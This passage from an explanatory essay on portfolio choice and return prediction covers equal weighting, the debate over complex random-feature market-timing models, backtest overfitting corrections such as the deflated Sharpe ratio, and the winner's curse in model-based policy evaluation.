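Gelmini and Uberti also tried estimation windows that keep all past data and holding periods of twelve months instead of one. Longer windows reduced trading and its costs, but still no rule systematically beat 1/N.

### When optimisation should win

Equal weighting is hard to beat partly because it is often close to optimal. Yuan and Zhou prove that if a single factor explains the expected returns of all the assets, and their remaining risks can be diversified away, the Sharpe ratio of an equally weighted portfolio approaches the best possible as the number of assets grows.

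For example, suppose the factor earns 0.6% a month above cash with a volatility of 4%. Half of the 24 shares have a beta to the factor of 0.5 and half have a beta of 1.5, and each share has independent noise of 8% a month. The best possible portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.141 and equal weighting has 0.139, so even perfect estimates would improve the ratio very little.

Real markets don't fit this description exactly. Yuan and Zhou drew shares at random from the S&P 500 and found that 1/N did almost as well as the index, but worse than the best portfolio in hindsight. To decide whether that gap is large enough to justify estimation, they compare Sharpe ratios. If equal weighting has a true Sharpe ratio of S, their formula implies that the plug-in portfolio has a higher one when

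N/T < θ²(θ² − S²) / (θ⁴ + S²).

The right-hand side is large when the best portfolio is good in absolute terms and also much better than equal weighting.

| Best attainable Sharpe ratio (monthly) | Sharpe ratio of 1/N | Highest N/T at which the plug-in rule wins | Most assets with 120 months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.293 | 35 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.103 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 7 |
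| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 1 |

These limits are rough for small numbers of assets. They also favour the plug-in rule, because they compare only Sharpe ratios. An investor who holds the plug-in portfolio at full size needs the longer critical windows given earlier.

Li similarly finds that the loss from equal weighting is larger when average returns are high and differ a lot between assets, and when volatilities are low. The loss also tends to be larger when correlations are either very low or very high. With low correlations there is more risk to diversify away, and with high correlations the best portfolio can gain from small differences between similar assets. But high correlations also made the 635% position possible, so an investor needs very accurate estimates to exploit those differences.

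Li also finds that equal weighting loses more when the investor is less risk-averse. The plug-in rule gains no advantage from this, because its expected loss grows in the same proportion.

Mixtures need less data than the plug-in rule. Yuan and Zhou find that combining 1/N with the plug-in or minimum-variance portfolio beats 1/N when the number of assets, N, is small relative to the number of months of data, T, but not when N is relatively large. When N exceeds T, the plug-in rule can't be computed without further assumptions, because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. In that case, they recommend adding information from outside the assets' own average returns and covariances, such as known pricing anomalies or machine-learning forecasts. In their tests, adding portfolios based on this information to 1/N improved its performance substantially, but they warn that such portfolios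 are not guaranteed to stay profitable.

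## Market timing with predicted returns

An investor who times the market decides each month how much to hold in shares and how much in cash. With a single risky asset there are no correlations to estimate, so a small error can't produce anything like the 635% position. But the investor must now forecast an average return that changes from month to month, which is even harder than estimating one that stays the same.

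The usual method starts from a signal such as the dividend yield, which is a year's dividends as a percentage of the share price. The investor runs a regression of each month's excess return on the previous month's signal, puts the latest value of the signal into the fitted equation, and divides the resulting forecast by γσ² to get the fraction of wealth to hold in shares. Suppose the fitted equation is

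forecast = −0.1% + 0.2 × dividend yield,

the market's volatility is 5% a month and the investor's risk aversion is 5. Then

- a yield of 1.5% gives a forecast of 0.2% and a holding of 16%
- a yield of 3% gives 0.5% and 40%
- a yield of 4.5% gives 0.8% and 64%.

The simple alternative is the historical average, the mean of all earlier excess returns. It requires one estimate, so it isn't quite a naive rule, but that estimate changes slowly. If it is 0.5%, the investor holds 40% in shares whatever the dividend yield. If 0.5% is correct and the dividend yield predicts nothing, an investor who moves to 16% or 64% in response to the yield loses 0.036% a month, more than a third of the 0.10% that the constant holding is worth.

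### Do the usual signals beat the historical average?

In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch (2008) tested the signals that economists had proposed, including valuation ratios, interest rates, credit spreads, inflation and new share issues, all in the same way. They refitted each signal's regression over time, using only the data available at each date, and compared its errors with those of the historical average. Most of the regressions had predicted poorly for thirty years, both in sample and out of sample, and the estimated relationships looked unstable. They concluded that the regressions would not have helped an investor to time the market profitably.

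Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would use such forecasts unadjusted. They set a coefficient to zero if it had the opposite sign to the one that theory implies (for example, if a high dividend yield seemed to predict low returns). They also set negative forecasts to zero, because investors would not hold risky shares that they expected to earn less than cash. With these restrictions, many of the regressions beat the historical average. The improvements in out-of-sample R² were small but useful to investors.

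In the example, the forecast turns negative when the dividend yield falls below 0.5%, and the unrestricted rule then shorts the market. Since the holding is proportional to the forecast, raising negative forecasts to zero has the same effect as banning short sales. This limits the damage from the most extreme estimates, as the ban does in portfolio choice. Campbell and Thompson proposed their restrictions in response to results they had already seen, which is a reason for some caution. However, the restrictions are weak, and Merton had recommended the second one decades earlier.

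*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested the 17 original variables and 29 newer ones from 26 papers, using data to the end of 2021. Although the samples included the periods in which the original researchers had found their results, more than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. That leaves at most nine or ten of the 29. Only a small number of variables, old or new, still performed reasonably well both in and out of sample.

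Guo and Wachter's rule of thumb implies that a poor out-of-sample R² doesn't prove a signal is worthless. But an investor who took these forecasts at face value would mostly have done worse than one who used the historical average.

### Regressions with thousands of signals

These regressions assume a straight-line relationship between returns and one or a few signals, but the true relationship may be more complicated. For example, the dividend yield might matter only when interest rates are low. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) claim that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better.

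They start with 15 ordinary predictors, namely 14 of Goyal and Welch's variables and the previous month's market return. From these they generate up to 12,000 new signals, called *random Fourier features*. To make a pair of features, the researcher

1. draws a random weight for each predictor,
2. multiplies each predictor by its weight and adds up the results,
3. multiplies the sum by a fixed number, the bandwidth parameter, which is 2 here,
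4. takes the sine and the cosine.

With just two predictors, valued at 0.5 and −1 this month, and random weights of 1.2 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.3. Doubling it gives 0.6, so the two features are sin 0.6 = 0.56 and cos 0.6 = 0.83. The weights stay the same every month, so the features change only when the predictors do. The individual features have no interpretation, but a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth curve. The procedure amounts to a two-layer neural network in which the first layer is random and only the second is fitted to the data.

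A regression on these features has many more coefficients than observations. Suppose there is one observation, a return of 2%, and two features that both equal 1. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit the return exactly, such as (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). *Ridge regression* gives a unique solution by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty, z times the sum of the squared coefficients. With z = 2, the coefficients are 0.5 each, so the fitted return is 1% instead of 2%. As z approaches zero, the coefficients approach (1, 1), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Researchers call this limit *ridgeless* regression.

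Ridgeless regression has no explicit penalty, but once there are more features than observations, adding features still shrinks the coefficients. Fitting a single value of 2 with two features that both equal 1 gives coefficients of 1 each, and their squares sum to 2. With a hundred such features, each coefficient is 0.02 and the squares sum to 0.04. This shrinkage explains *double descent*. As the number of features P approaches the number of observations T, only one set of coefficients fits the data, and it can be very large, so forecasts become very bad. Beyond that point, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and ridgeless regression picks the smallest. Adding features makes that set smaller still, and forecasts improve again.

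Ridgeless forecasts can improve as features are added even if none of the features predicts returns. If the features are independent and the ratio of features to observations, c = P/T, is greater than 1, noise in the coefficients raises the mean squared error by σ²/(c − 1), where σ² is the variance of returns. The increase is ten times σ² at c = 1.1, equal to σ² at c = 2 and a thousandth of σ² at c = 1,001, because the forecasts become smaller as c grows. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this result in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* to argue that falling errors in very large models are not evidence of a signal.

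If there is a signal, a large ridgeless model captures little of it. Let B be the variance of the part of returns that the features could predict and σ² the variance of the rest. According to a formula that Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, extend to changing relationships, the forecast error in a stable environment exceeds σ² by

(1 − 1/c)B + σ²/(c − 1).

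A forecast of zero every month has an excess error of B. The ridgeless forecast is better only if B/σ² is greater than c/(c − 1), which requires more than half of the variation in returns to be predictable. Monthly return forecasts rarely have an R² above 5%. By this measure, a large model needs an explicit penalty to have any chance of beating a forecast of zero.

### The evidence for complexity

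Kelly and colleagues judge the forecasts by trading profits instead of squared errors. Their investor's holding in the market equals the forecast. In their theory, the expected profit rises with the number of features, because more features approximate the true relationship better. Volatility explodes around P = T and then falls as the coefficients shrink. The Sharpe ratio therefore tends to increase with complexity. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides on this research, Kelly (2025) advises the analyst to "use the largest P you can compute".

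To test this, Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return of the US stock market with data from 1926 to 2020. They refitted the model every month on only the previous twelve months, so a model with 12,000 features had a thousand coefficients for every observation. The results resembled the theory. As features were added, volatility rose sharply until there were about as many features as months and then fell, while average profits kept rising. The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Kelly and colleagues also report Sharpe ratios that rise with the number of features for international shares, bonds and futures.

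A Sharpe ratio of 0.4 is lower than the 0.51 from buying and holding the market between 1931 and 2020 in Guo and colleagues' data. The strategy's appeal is its alpha relative to the market. The alpha's t-statistic (the alpha divided by its standard error) was 2.9, and values above about 2 count as significant. The annual *information ratio*, which is the alpha divided by the volatility of the part of the return unrelated to the market, was about 0.3. Combining the strategy with the market in the best proportion would have raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about 0.59.

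A model is very unlikely to learn this from twelve observations, because most of the predictors hardly change within a year and a year's average return is mostly noise.

### What the model does with twelve months of data

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) argues that the model learns almost nothing from its twelve-month training window and that its profits have another source. When a ridgeless regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. An investor with 12,000 features and a twelve-month window is therefore in effect using twelve weights, one for each month.

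The weight on a past month depends mainly on how similar the predictors were then to the predictors now. For a large number of random Fourier features with a bandwidth parameter of 2, the similarity between two months is close to

exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between the two sets of predictors. The regression also adjusts for the similarity of the past months to one another, and a rescaling of the features changes the formula slightly.

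Predictors such as the dividend yield move slowly, so the most recent month is usually the most similar. Suppose d² grows by 0.1 per month. The similarity is then 0.82 for last month, 0.30 for six months ago and 0.09 for a year ago. If the predictors move twice as much, d² grows four times as fast, and the similarities fall to 0.45, 0.01 and almost zero.

The forecast is therefore high after recent gains and low after recent losses, which makes the strategy a form of *momentum* trading. It also takes larger positions when the predictors have been less volatile, a combination Nagel calls volatility-timed momentum. The model would trade this way whether or not momentum was profitable, because the weights come from the predictors and not from any pattern in returns.

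With decades of data, the same method would be more sensible, because it would average the returns that followed months long ago when the dividend yield and the other predictors were close to their present values. A twelve-month window is too short to include such months.

To check his explanation, Nagel built a simple substitute that takes a weighted average of the last twelve monthly returns, with weights declining linearly from the latest month to the oldest, and divides it by the average variance of the 15 predictors. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the large model. Nagel left out a step that scales returns by their recent volatility, because it can create slight predictability where there is none. With that step, the large model's ratio was 0.30. When he controlled for the simple rule as well as the market, the large model's alpha fell by about two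 thirds, and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9.

### Two tests on altered data

A model that had learned from the data that momentum is profitable should stop following momentum when it isn't. Nagel added a simulated component to the market's returns in which losses tend to follow gains, and reran the model. The model still bought after gains, and its information ratio fell to −0.19.

The t-statistic of that loss was only −1.8. The added component has a standard deviation of 10% a month, about twice the market's usual volatility, so no method could learn much from twelve months of data, and a failure to profit would mean little. A model that learned nothing and had no built-in tendency should break even on average, but this one lost money the way a momentum rule would.

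In his second test, Nagel kept the actual returns and scrambled the predictors. He randomly flipped the signs of their monthly shocks, which destroyed most of the information in their movements but preserved how slowly they moved and when they were volatile. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. This is stronger evidence than the first test because it uses actual returns. But the timing of the predictors' volatility may still contain real information, since the scrambling preserved it.

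Nagel also calculated how much a model could learn if everything were in its favour. Suppose returns really depend on 12,000 independent features and the investor observes all of them. Twelve months of data reveal something about only twelve directions in a space of 12,000. With the strength of predictability that Kelly and colleagues assume in their own numerical examples, the attainable Sharpe ratio is

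| Number of features | Realistic noise | No noise at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.06 a year | about 0.30 a year |
| 12,000 | 0.02 a year | 0.10 a year |

The large model's actual results are close to what it could achieve with 1,200 features if returns contained no noise, which is an unrealistic assumption. However, the calculation also assumes that the signal is spread evenly over independent features, and features built from the same 15 predictors are far from independent. If the true relationship is much simpler than the calculation assumes, the investor could learn more of it from twelve months of data, but wouldn't need thousands of parameters to describe it.

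### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original work. They also explain how complex models learn in small samples. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on shrinkage, and they stress limits to learning and the shrinkage that happens without an explicit penalty.

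Daniel Buncic, one of several critics the reply covers, found that the advantage of large models disappears after two changes. He added an intercept, a constant term that lets the regression fit the average return directly, and he changed the order of averaging. Because the features are random, Kelly and colleagues repeat the procedure with up to a thousand sets of random weights, measure each set's performance and average the results. Buncic averaged the forecasts first and then measured the combined forecast's performance. This is closer to what an investor could do, and it helps small models most, because their forecasts depend heavily on the random draw.

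Nagel reports that Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging the forecasts of many small models amounts to building a large one. This is reasonable, since a thousand models with two features each have two thousand features between them. According to Korean seminar slides titled *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud say they left out the intercept to keep the model from picking up the momentum effect, and that models with an intercept are strongly correlated with momentum strategies. They add that small models may have high Sharpe ratios but have much lower information ratios.

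Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer time its trades by volatility. The two placebo tests therefore don't conflict, and together they suggest that the strategy depends on the actual history of the predictors' volatility but on little else in the predictors.

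Guo and colleagues also report the argument that Nagel's rule is an unfair benchmark because he designed it after studying the model's behaviour. This objection matters for judging which strategy an investor in 1930 would have chosen, but it matters less for explaining where the profits came from, since that can only be done afterwards.

### The missing intercept

Guo and colleagues avoid the charge of hindsight by using an obvious benchmark, the average return over the training window. They call it the historical average, but with a twelve-month window it differs from Goyal and Welch's benchmark, which averages all past returns. An investor who trades on the twelve-month average holds more after a good year and less after a bad one, which is itself a simple momentum strategy.

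A ridge regression doesn't penalise its intercept, so as the penalty grows, the other coefficients shrink towards zero and the forecast approaches the average return in the window. Guo and colleagues prove that this average is the best forecast in their setting when the features predict nothing. They also compare three versions of the model with 12,000 features. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios and t-statistics for 1931–2020, using the penalty that gave the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study.

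| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic after also allowing for the twelve-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold the market | 0.51 | | |
| Twelve-month average | 0.43 | 2.70 | |
| Large model, no intercept (original version) | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Large model with an intercept | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Large model, no intercept, centred features | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

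With an intercept, the model becomes nearly equivalent to the twelve-month average. The two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.97, and the model adds nothing significant. Even without a penalty, the correlation is 0.86.

In the last row, the model has no intercept, and the researchers centred each feature by subtracting its average over the window. Nearly all the profit disappears. Many features barely change within a year, and one that stays between 0.80 and 0.82 for twelve months works almost like a constant, so its coefficient can reproduce the average return without an intercept. Centring prevents this. The model's profits therefore came mainly from forecasting the recent average, and its predictions of which months within the year would be better contributed little.

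Guo and colleagues quote Kelly and Malamud's argument that an intercept is unnecessary because the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. But the model uses returns scaled by their recent volatility, and those average 0.16 standard deviations, with a t-statistic of 5. The square of that average is about 2.5% of the variance, several times as large as a typical predictive R², so omitting the intercept can easily hide a signal or create a false one.

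The twelve-month average doesn't fully explain the original version. The correlation between their returns is only 0.50, and the remaining t-statistic of 1.81 is significant at the 10% level. Volatility timing may account for some of the difference. In the same data, a rule that ignores past returns and holds more of the market when the predictors are less volatile had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.1.

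Guo and colleagues also replaced each window's features with a block of features from a randomly chosen period, and repeated this a hundred times. The model with the real features had a lower Sharpe ratio than about two thirds of the models with replaced features. This version included an intercept and used cross-validation on a single held-out month in each window to choose the penalty. That choice must have been very noisy, but the noise affected the real and replaced features alike.

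The profits were also concentrated in the early decades. With an intercept and the same penalty as in the table, the t-statistic of the alpha was 3.3 before 1975 and 0.9 afterwards. For the twelve-month average, it fell from 3.0 to 0.9. Nagel likewise finds that his simple rule and the large model made nearly all their gains beyond the market before the 1970s.

### When the relationship changes

Coqueret and Laguerre study what happens when the link between predictors and returns changes after the model has been fitted, which they call *posterior drift*. They reran the market-timing strategy over separate fifteen-year periods, about as long as they expect a typical investor to hold it. With the original bandwidth, the average return was about 4% a month over the full sample, but 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. These levels mean little because they depend on how the forecasts are scaled,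 but the differences show how much the return depends on when the investor starts. Larger bandwidths gave steadier results with much lower returns.

The good result for 2005–2019 is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that the strategy stopped working after 1975. They measure what the strategy adds to holding the market, whereas the 2005–2019 figures include whatever it earned from market exposure.

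Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, examines when a model with random features can have smaller forecast errors than a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, the model can't beat zero however strong the signal is relative to the noise. Above it, the signal must exceed a minimum strength, which falls as the penalty rises. If the target relationship is spread evenly over all directions, the model never beats zero.

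Drift raises the minimum signal strength. It also weakens the case for adding features, because if the signal is weaker in the new data than in the training data, the resulting loss of relative accuracy grows with the number of features. Laguerre uses the theory to set the smallest penalty that would protect an investor against a given loss of signal, and reports that portfolios built this way did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy. That comparison doesn't show whether they would also beat the twelve-month average.

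### What would decide the dispute

New data on the US market won't soon settle whether the large model's advantage is real. In Nagel's test, its annual information ratio was 0.10 after allowing for the market and for volatility-timed momentum. If the true ratio is 0.10, reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take about (2/0.10)² = 400 years of returns.

Simulations could help more quickly. Researchers could keep the real predictors and generate returns from a known nonlinear relationship, with realistic noise and no momentum. If a model trained on twelve months of this data made substantial profits, and those profits disappeared when the predictors were scrambled, Nagel's account would be wrong or at least incomplete. Both sides would have to agree in advance on how to scramble the predictors, because their existing placebo tests treat the predictors' volatility differently, and that is the point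 in dispute. Markets in which returns have tended to reverse would provide a similar test with real data.

A model that learns should usually improve with more data, but the market-timing model does better with twelve months of training than with longer windows. Its defenders could answer that relationships change, which makes old data misleading. Related models that choose among thousands of individual shares do improve, with much higher Sharpe ratios after 360 months of training than after twelve. Nagel takes this as a sign that they capture something real, and he stresses that his criticism does not apply to complex models in general.

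Leaving a gap between the training window and the forecast month would help separate these explanations. If the model trains on twelve months that ended a year ago, its forecasts can't draw on the latest returns. A relationship that changes slowly should still help predict returns despite the gap, while profits from recent momentum should mostly disappear.

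## Why backtests and model-based evaluations overstate value

A backtest, such as the rolling-window test, simulates how a rule would have performed on historical data. If a researcher tries many rules on the same history and reports the best, the reported result partly reflects luck, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. A similar problem arises when an analyst uses the same fitted model both to choose a policy and to predict how well it will do, because the errors that made the policy look best also raise its predicted value.

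### The best of a hundred worthless rules

Suppose a researcher tests 100 trading rules on 120 months of returns. The rules are all worthless, with true Sharpe ratios of zero, and their returns are independent. Each measured monthly ratio has a standard error of 1/√120, or 0.091. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best rule has an expected Sharpe ratio of

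2.51 × 0.091 = 0.23 a month, or 0.79 a year.

That is better than the 0.51 a year from simply holding the US stock market between 1931 and 2020.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, monthly | Annual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.44 | 1.54 |

The last row is plausible. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out that even a simple moving-average rule has at least five settings: two averaging periods, thresholds for buying and selling, and a limit on losses. Ten values for each setting give 100,000 versions, which a researcher can try on thousands of securities.

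An ordinary significance test doesn't detect the problem. A monthly ratio of 0.23 over 120 months has a t-statistic of 2.5 and a one-sided P-value of 0.006, but that P-value is valid only for a single test. The best of 100 worthless rules has a 46% chance of doing at least this well.

The expected best ratio falls slowly as the history gets longer, and with 480 months of data it is half as large. It is also smaller if the rules are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 has an expected monthly ratio of 0.11, about the same as the best of six independent rules.

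Many researchers set aside part of the data and test the chosen rule on it. This works if they do it once, but if they test 1,000 worthless rules, about 50 will pass a 5% test on the first half of the data, and two or three of those will pass again on the second half. Bailey and colleagues add that researchers usually know how markets behaved in the period they set aside, which can influence the design of the rule. They also cite advice against using this method with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 83 years of monthly returns.

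### Correcting for the number of trials

The simplest correction multiplies the P-value by the number of tests. Suppose the best of 100 rules has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30 over 120 months. Its two-sided P-value is 0.001, which becomes 0.10 after the correction. A single rule with a P-value of 0.10 would have a ratio of 0.15, so the correction cuts the reported ratio in half. Harvey (2013) calls this kind of reduction a "haircut" and proposes a way to calculate it. Multiplying by the number of tests is too harsh when the rules are similar, because testing a hundred near-copies of one rule is hardly different from testing that rule once.

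The test in Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) accounts for similarities among rules by using the returns of every rule the researcher tried.

1. Subtract the benchmark's return from each rule's return in every month, and average the differences for each rule.
2. Subtract each rule's average from its own monthly differences, so that every rule now exactly matches the benchmark over the whole history.
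3. Build many artificial histories by bootstrapping blocks of months, as in Ledoit and Wolf's test, keeping all the rules' returns for a month together.
4. Record the best rule's average in each artificial history.

The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best rule does at least as well as the best rule did in the real data. Near-copies of a rule rise and fall together in the artificial histories, so adding them barely raises the performance needed for a low p-value. But step 2 treats even very poor rules as if they were as good as the benchmark, so adding many volatile, losing rules makes it harder for a good one to pass.

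Bailey and colleagues say that corrections of this type suit trading rules based on an econometric equation, and that most rules are not based on one. That objection doesn't seem to apply to the steps above, since they use only returns.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both the number of trials and returns that are not normal. Their method compares the measured ratio SR with SR₀, the best ratio one would expect from the same number of worthless trials. The test statistic is

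(SR − SR₀) / √((1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²) / (T − 1)),

where s is the skewness of the returns and k their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are (0 and 3 for a normal distribution). The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below this number. An article from CAIA, an association of investment analysts, lists what the researcher needs: the shape of the returns, the length of the record, the number of independent trials, and the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials.

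For the rule with a ratio of 0.30, SR₀ is 0.23 and the denominator is 0.094, so the deflated ratio is 77%, below the usual 95% threshold. If the researcher reports only 10 trials, SR₀ drops to 0.14 and the rule passes. The result depends heavily on the number of trials, which outsiders usually can't check. Even an honest researcher may struggle to say how many independent trials a hundred related rules amount to.

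The deflated Sharpe ratio is also stricter than it looks. The best of 100 worthless rules would reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 only about 5% of the time, but the method puts that chance at 23%. This is because the formula uses the sampling error of a single rule, and the highest Sharpe ratio among 100 rules varies much less from one history to another.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues define the *probability of backtest overfitting* as how often the rule that wins on one part of the history does worse than the median rule on the rest. To estimate it, the researcher cuts the history into an even number of blocks, picks the best rule on half of them, ranks that rule among all the rules on the other half, and repeats this for every possible split. The number of splits rises from 6 with four blocks to 12,870 with sixteen.

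Suppose there are four blocks and three rules. Rule X earns 8% in the first block and loses 1% in each of the others. Rule Y earns 1% in every block, and rule Z stays in cash. X has the highest total return, 5%, so a researcher looking only at the whole history would choose it. There are six ways to choose a rule on two blocks and test it on the other two. In the three splits that use the first block to choose, X wins and then comes last in the test. In the other three, Y wins and then comes second, which is the median. The chosen rule falls below the median in three of the six splits, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 50%.

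In one of the paper's examples, the estimate was 74%. The winning versions all had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the blocks used to choose them, but 78% had negative ratios on the remaining blocks. For a real investment strategy, the estimate was about 4%, and only 3% of the ratios on the remaining blocks were negative.

The procedure doesn't require a model of returns, and it works with any performance measure that the researcher can calculate on part of the history. However, it compares rules only with one another. If every version of a strategy is equally profitable, the winner on one half will fall below the median on the other half about half the time, so the estimate will be near 50% even though an investor could safely use any version. If all the versions lose money but some reliably lose less, the estimate will be low. The researcher can also lower it by adding versions that are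 obviously bad, or by leaving out failed ones that would have shown that the winner was lucky.

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies with an estimate above 5%. They also calculate that sixteen blocks give the estimate to within one percentage point, but this calculation treats the thousands of splits as independent. The splits all reuse the same sixteen blocks, so the uncertainty is much larger. For a similar reason, we can't conclude much from their finding that rules with higher in-sample ratios tend to have lower out-of-sample ones. Each split divides the same fixed history in two, so when one half contains more of a rule's good months, the other must contain fewer.

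### Published signals after publication

Journals favour signals that worked, and readers can't see how many others the researchers tried. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 published signals for choosing among shares. They compared the returns of portfolios based on each signal during the original sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

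Returns were 26% lower than in the original sample during the period between the end of that sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 1% a month in the original sample would have earned 0.74% a month in the first period and 0.42% in the second.

In the middle period few investors had read the research, so most of the first drop should reflect luck in the original sample. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on this statistical bias, because some investors may have traded on the findings before publication. They attribute the further 32-point fall to readers who traded on the signals, reducing the profits. Other changes over the same years, such as cheaper trading, could also have contributed.

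The average signal seems to have been real but overstated. If all the signals had been flukes, their returns would have fallen to about zero as soon as the original samples ended. The cause of the decline hardly matters to an investor today, but it affects the remedy. A correction for multiple testing can remove the statistical bias, but it can't account for how many other people will trade on the same idea.

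### Trading agents built on language models

Backtests of trading agents built on language models can also overstate value because the model may have been trained on text written long after the simulated trades. A model trained on text up to 2025 has processed articles about how the pandemic affected share prices in 2020. Its simulated trades in January 2020 may therefore draw on hindsight, even if the researcher supplies only news and prices from before each trade.

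A rolling window doesn't prevent this leakage, because the leaked information is in the model's parameters. Removing names and dates should help, though a company's accounts may still be distinctive enough to identify it.

A cleaner test uses only the period after the training data ends, preferably with live trading. Such records are short, and after one year an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1, so a measured ratio of 1.5 could be luck. Live trading doesn't remove the selection problem either, because if twenty agents with no skill trade for a year, the best has an expected ratio of about 1.9. One year may also contain only a rising market, which favours any agent that mostly holds shares.

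### Scoring a policy with a fitted model

Market data show what every share earned, whether or not the investor held it. In many other decisions, people see only the outcome of the action they took. If an agency sends a refugee to Denver, nobody finds out whether the same person would have found work in Atlanta. Analysts often use a fitted model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes, which is called *model-based evaluation*.

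In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked for such evaluations in ten years of *Management Science* articles. They found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the size of the improvement. All but two judged the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decision. Only nine gave a confidence interval, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation. The search selected papers whose abstracts report an improvement, so the practice may be less common in other work. A policy may also be good even if its evaluation is faulty.

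Let R be the model's error for a given person and action, meaning the predicted outcome minus the true expected outcome. Then

predicted value of the policy − true value = average of R over the actions the policy selects.

A model whose errors average zero on the historical actions can still greatly overstate the value of a new policy, because the policy tends to choose actions with high predictions, and those predictions are more likely to be too high.

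Authors often defend model-based evaluation by saying that their model is accurate and stable, that the historical actions were random, that the model is flexible enough to contain the truth, or that they used separate data to choose and to evaluate the policy. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples to show that these defences aren't enough.

*A model of the wrong form.* In the first example, rescaled here, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose until it reaches 100 at a dose of 99, then falls to zero at a dose of 100. The historical doses were random and evenly spread between 0 and 100. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and the line explains 96% of the variation in benefit. Because the line keeps rising, the analyst recommends a dose of 100 and predicts a benefit of 99.5, but the actual benefit at that dose is zero.

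The model is accurate on the historical doses because only one in a hundred fell in the range where its predictions are badly wrong. Randomising the doses doesn't help, because the error comes from the shape of the line. Splitting the data doesn't help either, because the analyst would get the same line from each half.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unusual, but they argue that less extreme conditions can cause problems when people differ in many ways and there are many possible actions. Some combinations of person and action will be rare, and a model can be badly wrong about those with little effect on its overall accuracy.

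*A flexible model with a penalty.* One might hope to avoid this by using a model that can represent the truth. The second example has two cities, A and B, and a score x for each person, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each point of the score adds $100 to monthly earnings in either city, so moving people cannot change total earnings. The model lets the effect of the score differ between the cities:

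earnings = β₁x + β₂x (the second term only in city B).

The true coefficients are 100 and 0, so the model can represent the truth. (The original example also lets average earnings differ between the cities, but the true difference is zero.) Almost everyone in the data lived in B, where the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, 100. Ridge regression sets both to about 50 because an equal split minimises its penalty on large coefficients.

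The predictions for B are right. In A, the model predicts that someone with a score of −1 will earn $50 below average, but the true figure is $100 below. An agency using the model would move everyone with a negative score to A and expect average earnings to rise by about $20, but the true gain is zero.

An analyst who refits the model on new data will find the same imaginary gain, because the penalty again splits the coefficient evenly. The data would correct the error if enough people were in A, but in the proof A becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so the error persists.

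Splitting the data works for the A/B tests that Berman and colleagues studied because each version's average result is an unbiased estimate. A regression model of how each person would respond to each action rarely gives unbiased estimates.

### A simulated world in which no policy helps

Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to American cities. In *Science* in 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed that agencies use a machine-learning method that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assigns people to maximise predicted employment within each location's capacity. They reported employment gains of roughly 40% to 75%, based on the model's own predictions.

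In the simulation, a refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Suppose two refugees have personal effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and two cities with one place each have effects of 0.4 and 0.2. Sending the first refugee to the first city gives chances of 0.5 and 0.2. Swapping them gives 0.4 and 0.3. The expected number employed is 0.7 either way. In general, no assignment can improve the total when every location is full.

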